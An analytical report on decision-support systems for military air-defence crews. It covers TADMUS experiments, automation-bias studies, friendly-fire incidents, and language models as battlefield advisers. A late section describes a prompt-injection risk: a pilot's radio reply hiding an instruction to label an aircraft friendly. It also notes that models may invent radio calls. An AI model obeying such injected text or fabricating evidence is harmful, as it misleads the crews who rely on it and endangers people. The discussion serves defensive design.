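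The airspace errors point to a problem for any system that times its steps by range. Johnston, Paris and Smith explain in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System* (1999) that the rules required a crew to check that an aircraft had left its territorial airspace before warning it. In the Persian Gulf, an aircraft might already be close enough to fire by then, and inexperienced students often mishandled this situation. A prompt based only on range could recommend a warning before the rules allowed one, but waiting until the aircraft left its airspace could leave the pilot too little time to respond.

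In the pilot sessions, Hutchins and Kowalski counted two premature warnings, far fewer than the late ones. Only one of the ten teams turned its ship to see whether a suspicious contact would follow. A few teams used fire-control radar, but mostly because they were about to engage. They could have used it earlier to see how the aircraft's pilot reacted.

### The 1996 evaluation

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team played two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios presented many ambiguous contacts in a short time. Observers checked once a minute and found the two senior officers using the prototype in 66% of checks.

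| Measure | How the researchers judged it | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Critical contacts | Officers named the most important tracks at three points, and five experts made their own list | Significantly more early and midway through; similar late on |
| Defensive actions | Experts checked whether teams acted in time against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and radar illuminations | Experts checked whether teams took these steps at specified times | No difference |
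| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Researchers counted them from recordings | Significantly fewer |

The early gain in recognising contacts matters most for a graduated response, because a crew that notices an aircraft at 60 miles can still query it, warn it twice and ask a fighter to look at it. By the end of a scenario, the dangerous aircraft was probably obvious on any display, but few of those steps would still have been possible.

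Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the prototype's windows separately, so it isn't clear how much the Response Manager contributed to these gains. Officers used it often, but they also often used the two windows showing a track's data and its history. The improvement in defensive actions could have come from seeing that an aircraft was descending rather than from seeing the next step in the plan. The version tested was also earlier than the one the researchers described in most detail, and it wasn't linked to the main map.

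The evaluation was also too small to show whether the prototype would stop a crew from shooting at the wrong aircraft. In the baseline experiment, officers wrongly engaged an aircraft twice in 24 runs. At that rate, the 16 runs without the prototype would include only one or two such errors, so even preventing all of them would not have produced a statistically reliable difference.

### Why the number of warnings didn't change

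The result for warnings and illuminations is the hardest to interpret. The scoring used the ROE as the standard, so a team lost credit if it didn't warn or illuminate a threatening track at the specified time. Several of the experts objected that these steps are provocative and a commander near a coast may have good reason to hold them back. An officer who understood the situation well might see that an aircraft was not an imminent threat and feel comfortable waiting.

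Morrison and colleagues had predicted that better-informed teams would take defensive actions earlier and provocative ones later, so this explanation was more than an excuse for a disappointing result. But the unchanged number of warnings doesn't confirm their prediction, because it could have several causes.

The total number of warnings could have stayed the same because the prototype had no effect on them, or because its effects cancelled out. For example, if it reminded crews of five warnings they would have forgotten and convinced them that five others were unnecessary, ten decisions would have improved without changing the total. Some evidence supports the explanation that it had no effect. The tested version did not show which actions the crew had taken or how aircraft had responded to warnings, and officers asked each other about these things as often as before.

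To settle the dispute, researchers would have to ask officers after each run why they had left out a step. Experts who didn't know which display the team had used could then judge whether the reason was good. This would distinguish officers who chose to hold back a warning from those who forgot it, which can't be done by counting missing warnings.

### The system combined with training

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Develop a Measure of Team Cognitive Efficiency* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2013) analysed the last TADMUS experiment, which involved 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork, and their commanding officers and tactical action officers also used the prototype system. The other eight teams had neither the training nor the system.

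The trained teams were significantly better at exchanging information, communicating and showing leadership. To assess their decisions, Johnston and colleagues combined performance and effort into one score:

$$E=\frac{z_P-z_W}{\sqrt2}.$$

Here $z_P$ is the team's performance and $z_W$ is one member's reported workload, both in standard deviations from the average. A positive score means the team did well relative to the effort that member reported.

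In the two command roles, the average score was 0.20 with the training and the system, and −0.32 without them. In the other four roles, it was −0.05 with them and 0.08 without. All six members of a team shared the same performance score, so this contrast between roles comes entirely from workload. Solving the formula for workload gives an effect about 0.9 standard deviations more favourable for the two command roles than for the other four. This is a large benefit for the people with the new display, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

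The trained teams' advantage was greatest for actions that were correct but late, especially in planning and carrying out steps such as warnings. Scores for late actions averaged 0.14 with the training and system and −0.18 without them. Scores for actions on time averaged 0.01 and −0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams were deciding more deliberately, which may be true, but a correct warning is useful only if the pilot still has time to obey it.

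In the 1996 evaluation, officers took more defensive actions on time, so the two experiments don't fully agree. They used different officers and scoring methods, and either could explain the difference.

The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, and they tested the training and the system only together. To refine the procedure, they had five other teams use the system without the training in 1998, but the 2013 analysis compares only the combination with the control group.

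Another limitation is that the simulated aircraft did not react to anything the crew did, so a warning could never persuade a pilot to turn away or provoke one into attacking. The experiment could therefore measure whether crews sent warnings, but not whether the warnings made anyone safer.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

These TADMUS results do not show how officers respond when a system's advice is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education.

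Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

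The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

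The second and third rows measure automation bias. The percentages in the third row are higher because they cover only trials in which the advice was wrong, so they better measure how often bad advice misled people. In both rows, the cadets were about half as likely to be misled.

Skill may explain part of this. The public scored 52% in practice rounds with two possible answers, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. They think West Point's training may be responsible but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Timing could also have contributed, because the public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

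Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of correct advice algorithm aversion, and their figures for it probably exaggerate distrust. They describe these results as covering cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets faced 1,180 easier questions in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which would give about 524 trials. The published count is 516, so it seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even when the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse to the algorithm. The researchers also say that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

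Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% of those from one described as still being tested. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both. The descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right, although paying attention to testing is generally sensible. An official label such as "approved" could similarly lead officers to trust a system in conditions where nobody has tested it.

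The participants were students answering a survey, and the cadets received a few bonus course points as a reward. The experiment didn't cover errors of omission, such as failing to notice a threat because the system gave no alert. Such errors would be especially dangerous for a crew that waits for prompts.

### Soldiers with robotic vehicles

Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, studied advice given during a continuing task. Two teams of 14 US soldiers each carried out ten simulated missions with crewed and robotic combat vehicles. In half the missions, a system suggested when to swap tasks or call a "play", such as a formation or battle drill, and the soldiers could decide whether to do so.

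Performance relative to workload was about half a standard deviation better with the system. The team whose members knew each other less well improved from −0.70 to 0.00, while the other improved from −0.27 to −0.07. Prompts may partly replace the coordination that familiar teammates already have, although two teams are too few to be sure.

With the Army system, commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners, whereas command roles benefited most in the last TADMUS experiment. This may be because the Navy built its prototype around two senior officers' decisions, while the Army system also helped drivers and gunners divide tasks. A system that reduces the rest of the crew's workload may be of little help to the person who has to approve each step.

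Mullins and Fiore measured performance by how quickly a team finished its mission. Speed is a reasonable measure for crossing terrain and defeating known enemies, but it would be a poor one for an encounter with an unidentified aircraft, because a crew could finish sooner by skipping a warning.

### Whether early advice anchors later decisions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first judgement when new evidence arrives. Morrison and colleagues report that officers in the TADMUS baseline tests, who had no advice from a machine, sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later.

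Staged advice could make this better or worse. If a system first recommends checking flight schedules, the crew can gather facts before committing to a view. If it first displays "high threat" and recommends a warning, the crew may interpret the pilot's later actions as hostile. None of these experiments tested whether a system's early recommendation influences later steps. The West Point participants received only one piece of advice about each aircraft, after they had given their own answer.

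A system could prompt the tactical action officer for a threat rating before showing its own, which may offer some protection against anchoring on the system's rating. However, the officer might then anchor on their own first answer, and Kahn and colleagues did not compare this order with the reverse.

Researchers could test anchoring by showing two groups of crews the same harmless aircraft. One group would see a mistakenly high threat rating at 60 miles, which the system would correct at 40 miles. The other group would see the correct rating throughout. Any difference in what the crews did at 20 miles would show the lasting effect of the first rating.

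Such a test would need many more crews than the TADMUS evaluation. If the mistaken rating raised the share of crews that fired from 10% to 25%, researchers would need about 100 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They could use fewer crews if they measured something more common than firing, such as how soon a crew switched on its fire-control radar.

### Repeated prompts and routine consent

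Crews using a staged system approve many harmless steps before they are asked to approve a dangerous one. A crew that approves a query and a first warning for 50 aircraft a week gives about 400 approvals in a month. Almost all of them are sensible, and the crew may never have seen a recommendation to engage. When one appears, an officer may approve it out of habit.

The closest evidence comes from research on automation in general. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point experiment couldn't create the trust that comes from consistent accuracy, because about half of the advice was wrong and each person saw only ten aircraft. Its low rates of automation bias may therefore be underestimates for a system that has been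 right for months.

The 1996 evaluation offers weak evidence that officers didn't simply do whatever the Response Manager listed. If they had, they would probably have warned and illuminated more aircraft than they did without it, but the numbers didn't rise. Still, each team used the prototype for only two test scenarios, too few for a habit of following the list to form.

None of these experiments tested whether repeated prompts lead to routine consent. Researchers could test this by having crews use a reliable system for several weeks and inserting one wrong recommendation on the first day and another near the end. They would need to do this for both a harmless step and an engagement, because officers might approve queries without thinking but still examine a request to fire. Alternatively, a crew that receives too many prompts may start to ignore them, including important ones.

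### Showing the evidence against a recommendation

The TADMUS prototype had a window called Basis for Assessment. It listed the evidence for and against the current view of a track, missing information, and the assumptions needed to accept that view. For example, it might show that treating an aircraft as a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon. The officer could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

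Officers told Morrison and colleagues that the Basis for Assessment window helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. But they generally spent more time on the windows in the upper half of the display, which gave quick facts about a track and the steps due. The researchers did not test the windows separately, so the officers' ratings are the only direct evidence that Basis for Assessment helped.

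Research outside the military suggests the design of such a window matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs led people to question a system's output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust. By this standard, the listed assumptions may be the most useful part of the window, because each one gives the crew something to check.

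None of these experiments measured whether seeing contrary evidence makes an officer more likely to reject a wrong recommendation. A direct test would give all crews the same advice, some of it wrong, and show only half the crews the contrary evidence. It should include slow and fast encounters. An officer with three minutes left can send a fighter to check an assumption, but one with 19 seconds left may lose the chance to send a warning while reading the evidence.

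## Real engagements in which the steps failed

In the TADMUS simulations, aircraft flew the same path whatever the crew did. Official investigations describe four cases with real pilots in which the steps failed. The crew of USS Stark had barely started the steps when an aircraft attacked. The crews of USS Vincennes, USS Gettysburg and several Patriot missile batteries fired at aircraft that were no threat to them. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the Navy started TADMUS in response to the Stark and Vincennes cases.

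### USS Stark, May 1987

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1987, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a censored copy of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Sharp's inquiry is more authoritative than a congressional one because his team cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

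The Stark's crew had plenty of notice. A US radar aircraft was tracking the fighter, and by 20:15 the captain knew the fighter was heading south over the Gulf. Another US ship repeatedly reported by radio that the fighter was flying like an aircraft about to attack a ship. The Stark's own radar tracked it continuously from 21:01.

A minute later, a sailor told the tactical action officer that the fighter would pass four nautical miles from the ship. The officer assumed it would fly by harmlessly. But an Exocet has a range of about 38 miles, so the pilot didn't need to come that close. At 21:05, when the fighter was 32.5 miles away, it turned towards the ship. Nobody in the combat information centre, where the crew monitors contacts and controls the weapons, noticed the turn at the time.

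At 21:03, with the fighter 43 miles away, the same sailor had asked to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer answered, "No, wait." A 20-second call and a 30-second pause for a reply would have ended by about 21:04, leaving three minutes to send another warning and lock fire-control radar onto the fighter, a lock the pilot could probably have detected.

Instead, the officer ordered warnings at about 21:07, as the pilot launched the first missile. The crew transmitted them at 21:08 without the fighter's course and speed, which the required wording included. The crew locked on at 21:09, and the first missile hit in the same minute. The second hit 20 to 30 seconds later. The ship never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

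The rules of engagement allowed the crew to act. They required captains to be ready to take "graduated action" and included the instruction "Do not stop after just one step". If a pilot ignored radio calls, the crew had to try something else to get the pilot's attention. Staff officers had also told the captain that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger, so ships had to identify themselves to unknown aircraft. The call at 21:03 would have been worth making even if the tactical action officer was right that the pilot meant no harm.

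Nobody approved a stronger step in time, and hardly anyone could have. The captain had gone to his cabin shortly before 21:00, and nobody told him that the ship's radar had found the fighter. The second-in-command came in at 21:04 to discuss administrative matters. He had the authority to direct the tactical action officer but didn't ask about the aircraft. An officer phoned for the captain at 21:07, but the captain was neither in his cabin nor on the bridge. The operator of the fire-control radar and close-in gun had left his post.

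The released copy omits Sharp's opinions, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes one. Sharp concluded that if the crew had used the ship's combat system properly, it could have protected the ship from the first hit.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

After the attack on the Stark, the US revised its rules for commanders in the Gulf to stress that they didn't have to wait for an opponent to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

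The timeline below comes from the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time, and distances are from the Vincennes.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | The ship's radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
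| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First warning on 243.0 MHz, the military distress channel |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | First warning on 121.5 MHz, the civilian distress channel; an operator reports a code that Iranian F-14 fighters use |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; the task force commander agrees but tells the ship to warn it first |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire and the crew illuminates the aircraft with fire-control radar |
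| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Another ship, USS Sides, sends the last warning on 121.5 MHz; operators on the Vincennes report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The captain turns the firing key; the missiles hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside a civilian air route and sent a civilian code throughout. The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the range setting on the code reader stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed the signal to reach the ship. The ship's main computer never linked the code to the airliner, but a crew member entered "F-14" beside the track on the large displays.

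The crew also looked for an innocent explanation. An operator checked the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late. The air route was 20 miles wide, but the display showed it as a single line, and the captain expected airliners to stay on that line. Flight 655 was more than three miles to one side of it.

### Why the warnings went unanswered

Investigators counted five warnings on the military channel and four on the civilian distress channel. Airliners don't normally carry a radio for the military channel. The pilot could have received the other four warnings, but was busy with take-off and talking to air traffic controllers, and probably wasn't monitoring the distress channel.

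Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have known whom they were for. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". Others gave a course, speed and altitude or position, but not the airliner's transponder code. Investigators recommended including the code in future warnings, since a pilot would recognise it at once.

A clearer warning can also be dangerous. On 8 June, less than a month earlier, USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot followed the ship's instructions to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

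### The misreported altitude

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, an operator on the Vincennes began repeatedly reporting that it was descending. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on to him without checking his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

Investigators thought the operator may have read out the shrinking range and others may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two himself. They also thought he may have been so sure of an attack that he unconsciously fitted the data to it, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

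General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". But Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this information alone would have settled the decision. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire.

The sequence of events suggests that the F-14 label contributed more to the decision to fire than the false altitude did. The captain announced the plan to fire two minutes before anyone is known to have told him of a descent. But he held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, so he still had some doubt, and the false altitude may have removed it.

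### Permission without a second look

The public version of the report omits most of the rules of engagement but states that the captain's main duty was to defend the ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack. Fogarty's team concluded that the captain had acted prudently and within the rules, given what the crew had told him and how little time he had.

The task force commander's agreement added authority but no new information, because the commander had no usable live data link with the Vincennes and couldn't check whether the aircraft was an F-14. He had to rely on the same mistaken report as the captain.

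Operators on USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, independently saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them recalled identifying it as a regular civilian flight. The captain of the Sides judged it no threat to his ship, partly because the aircraft wasn't emitting radar signals and an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Neither judgement appears to have reached the captain of the Vincennes.

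General Crist censured the air-defence adviser for failing to check the information. Admiral Crowe objected that the adviser's conduct wasn't culpable, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News identified the aircraft as one American and one British fighter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published an unclassified summary of its review of Patriot's performance.

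The system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The summary gives no timeline for either engagement. But once a crew believes a track is a missile, they have nobody to question or warn, and very little time, since a missile flying at 700 metres per second covers 20 km in less than 30 seconds.

The rules that the board describes allowed both kinds of shot. The batteries were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. Mislabeling a friendly aircraft as a missile therefore put it in a group that the batteries were there to engage.

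Human approval was a weak check because the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had mistaken one mission in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about nine false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Half of its missile reports would then have been wrong, even though it had correctly classified 99.98% of friendly flights.

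Operators had few other ways to check. The system meant to recognise friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links between air-defence units were also weak, and the board found that a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended better identification and data links, and more operator control over major actions.

In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter. The pilot thought the Patriot was an enemy missile system and attacked its radar.

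### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi forces had launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier group. The Gettysburg fired missiles at two US F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and another passed just behind the second jet.

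The crew had labelled the first jet an anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy's investigation found that both aircraft were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly" (Air Force Times, 2025). The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The ship's friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment had frequent faults. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the operators on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

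The published accounts mention no attempt to warn either jet. An incoming cruise missile is a hostile act under the standing US rules, so the cruise missile label gave the crew grounds to fire without warning. The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. At about this time, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and crew members ignored or didn't hear other calls to stop.

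The ship's captain decided to fire. Investigators called the decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", but accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his understanding of the situation. He had been surprised to learn that strike aircraft were staying airborne to defend the group, and had raised the matter with his superiors. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

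According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that watch teams across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the engagement but failed to challenge the mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident partly to a lack of joint training. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

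The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or to cruisers.

### The F-16 lost in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran, and rescuers recovered the pilot. Two days later, the US military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*).

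Accounts differ on how much the US military confirmed about the F-16's loss. Political Wire's *Downed F-16 Fighter Jet ‘Incorrectly Targeted’ by Own Side* (2026) quotes Agence France-Presse as reporting that the military didn't say whether anyone had shot the jet down. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) attributes the friendly-fire finding to US Central Command, which oversees US forces in the region. The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026) adds that US forces were responding to Iranian drones and missiles, and that an investigation was continuing.

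*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that four US fighters were lost to apparent friendly fire during the conflict. No official findings on the other three appear to be public. The December case involved one aircraft targeting another, so it may reveal little about ships or missile batteries. The case will be more relevant if investigators find that a shared display or data link supplied the wrong identity.

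### Where each case went wrong

| Case | Threat estimate | Choice of step | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | The crew expected the attacker to fly past | An officer delayed the first warning until the pilot was launching a missile | The captain was absent, and the second-in-command didn't step in |
| Vincennes | The crew mistook an airliner for a fighter | The crew sent warnings that the pilot probably didn't hear | The task force commander agreed without independent data |
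| Patriot | The system classified aircraft as missiles | The wrong label led directly to firing | Operators had learned to trust the software |
| Gettysburg | The crew mistook a fighter for a cruise missile | The crew fired, and calls to stop had no effect | The captain misunderstood the situation, and others failed to correct him |

The threat estimate was wrong in every case, but on the Stark the choice of step was probably the worse failure. The orders called for early radio contact because a pilot might attack without knowing whose ship it was. On the Vincennes, the crew followed most of the expected steps, and the captain waited longer than planned. The steps couldn't correct the mistaken identification because the crew took the pilot's silence as confirmation of it, whether or not the pilot could hear them.

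Approval can catch a mistake only if the approver knows something that the person asking doesn't. The task force commander had no such knowledge in 1988, but other watch teams in the strike group did in 2024, which makes the Gettysburg incident the clearest failure of oversight.

Correcting one kind of error can encourage the opposite one. Fogarty's team listed the attack on the Stark among the main reasons for the Vincennes captain's decision to fire. Both captains faced an approaching aircraft with incomplete information, but the Vincennes captain knew that the Stark's crew had waited and been attacked.

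These cases can't show how often staged responses fail, because investigators study disasters more closely than encounters that end quietly. US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges in the month before the Vincennes incident, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft. The day before the incident, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14.

### What staged advice might have changed

A system that recommended each step would probably have helped the Stark most. It could have prompted the crew to call the pilot, recalculated the remaining time when the fighter turned at 21:05, and shown that nobody was operating the fire-control radar. But a sailor had already recommended the call and the tactical action officer had refused. He might have dismissed a prompt on a screen too, although the turn would have justified repeating it.

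The same system could have made matters worse on the Vincennes. If the crew had entered the supposed F-14 as hostile, the airliner would have met all four of Rummel's sample conditions for "Engage" (hostile, approaching, warned and within 25 miles) more than two minutes before the captain fired. The captain held fire at 20 miles, and a recommendation to engage would have pushed him to shoot. A row of completed warnings might also have looked like strong evidence, although none had drawn a reply.

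A serious objection to staged advice is that if the identification is wrong, the system repeats the mistake at every step and gives it more authority.

Fogarty's team concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. The computer had the correct altitude and the civilian code, while the "F-14" label came from the crew. A system that compared the label with the computer's data could have shown that the supposed attacker had been climbing for six minutes. The track history in the TADMUS prototype would have made the climb easy to see.

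That remedy depends on good sensor data. The Patriot batteries' software misclassified the aircraft, so a recommendation based on that classification would also have been to fire. On the Gettysburg, the system would have needed to detect that its own identification equipment was faulty.

Suppose the Gettysburg's crew thought that an unknown track had a 20% chance of being a missile. Working IFF equipment gets a reply from 99% of friendly jets and never from a missile. If the track doesn't reply, the probability that it is a missile rises to 96%. But if the equipment is broken, no jet can reply and the probability stays at 20%. The system should then stop counting the missing reply as evidence and recommend asking the carrier which aircraft are still in the air.

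Even accurate contrary evidence may not stop an engagement. About three minutes before the Vincennes fired, an officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, but the crew continued to treat the aircraft as a fighter. A system could keep such a doubt on the display and prompt a second operator to read the altitude before recommending fire. The captain of the Vincennes had the few seconds this would take, but a Patriot crew facing a real missile might not.

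## Language models as advisers in a crisis

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to the text it receives. An officer or another program describes the situation, and the model lists possible steps with reasons, without needing a table entry for each type of contact. The description can include the rules of engagement, the captain's standing orders and the last hour of radio messages, all as ordinary text.

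A language model could have helped on the Gettysburg, where the captain had learned that strike aircraft were staying airborne but the crew thought every friendly jet had landed. A table of pre-planned responses can't take account of a remark about flight plans, but a language model that received the ship's messages could have connected the remark with the unknown track and recommended calling the carrier before firing.

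Unlike a response table, a language model may give different answers to the same description. Developers usually let a model choose among likely words partly at random, so it might recommend a warning on one run and the use of fire-control radar on the next. It may also recommend a step that nobody has authorised, or cite a radio call that never took place.

Even rare mistakes add up when a crew asks for advice at every step. If a model recommended too strong a response 2% of the time, and a crew consulted it four times for each of 50 aircraft a week, the crew would receive about four such recommendations every week.

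### How the parts fit together

Designers often divide the work among several agents, which are language models that can use other software and carry out a series of actions. Braga and colleagues describe such an arrangement in their September 2026 proposal for the Brazilian armed forces, which has no prototype yet. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An officer asks a question, such as how to respond to an approaching aircraft.
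2. A coordinating agent divides the question into smaller tasks.
3. Specialised agents carry out the tasks, using only the data and tools that each one needs. One might compare radar tracks with intercepted signals while another looks up what the aircraft can carry.
4. The system presents options in order of priority, with the evidence for each.
5. Any recommendation that would affect an operational or weapon system stops at an approval gate.

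The agents' permissions depend on where they are deployed. In administration, they could search logistics records fairly freely and write reports. On a ship, they could receive live sensor data but could only issue alerts and suggestions, such as a change of course or speed.

The approval step comes after the agents have selected and summarised the evidence. If one of them attached a fighter's identification code to an airliner's track, as a crew member did on the Vincennes, the captain would receive a fluent recommendation based on that mistake. The evidence behind each option therefore has to include the original data, so that someone can check the code against the track.

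Braga and colleagues also cite research showing that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. An encounter that runs from a query through two warnings to a decision about force is a long task by this standard.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a pilot's radio reply might include an instruction to classify the aircraft as friendly. A radio operator would find this suspicious, but an agent reading the transcript might obey it. In some tests that Braga and colleagues cite, attacks on groups of agents without adequate safeguards succeeded every time. Their proposal would stop outside text from changing how the agents treat trusted internal data.

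### Who uses them in late 2026

The clearest case is the United States, whose main platform is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence and speed up targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that language models let analysts question the data in plain English, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. The platform also includes an algorithm that ranks aircraft and weapons for a strike, so a recommendation from Maven may not come from a language model.

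Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, confirmed that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Scientific American notes that Claude summarised information and could not fire a weapon.

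The Pentagon then replaced Claude after Anthropic insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September all the Maven work had moved to other models and about 90% of the military's classified systems had switched. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael offered no test results, and the department was in court with Anthropic at the time.

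Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven also uses other kinds of AI to recognise objects in images, so the number of targets doesn't show how many strikes depended on a language model's advice.

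A newer project, the Department of War's Agent Network, comes closer to giving recommendations directly. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk reports that the network will recommend courses of action, and the department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence official outside the project said tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

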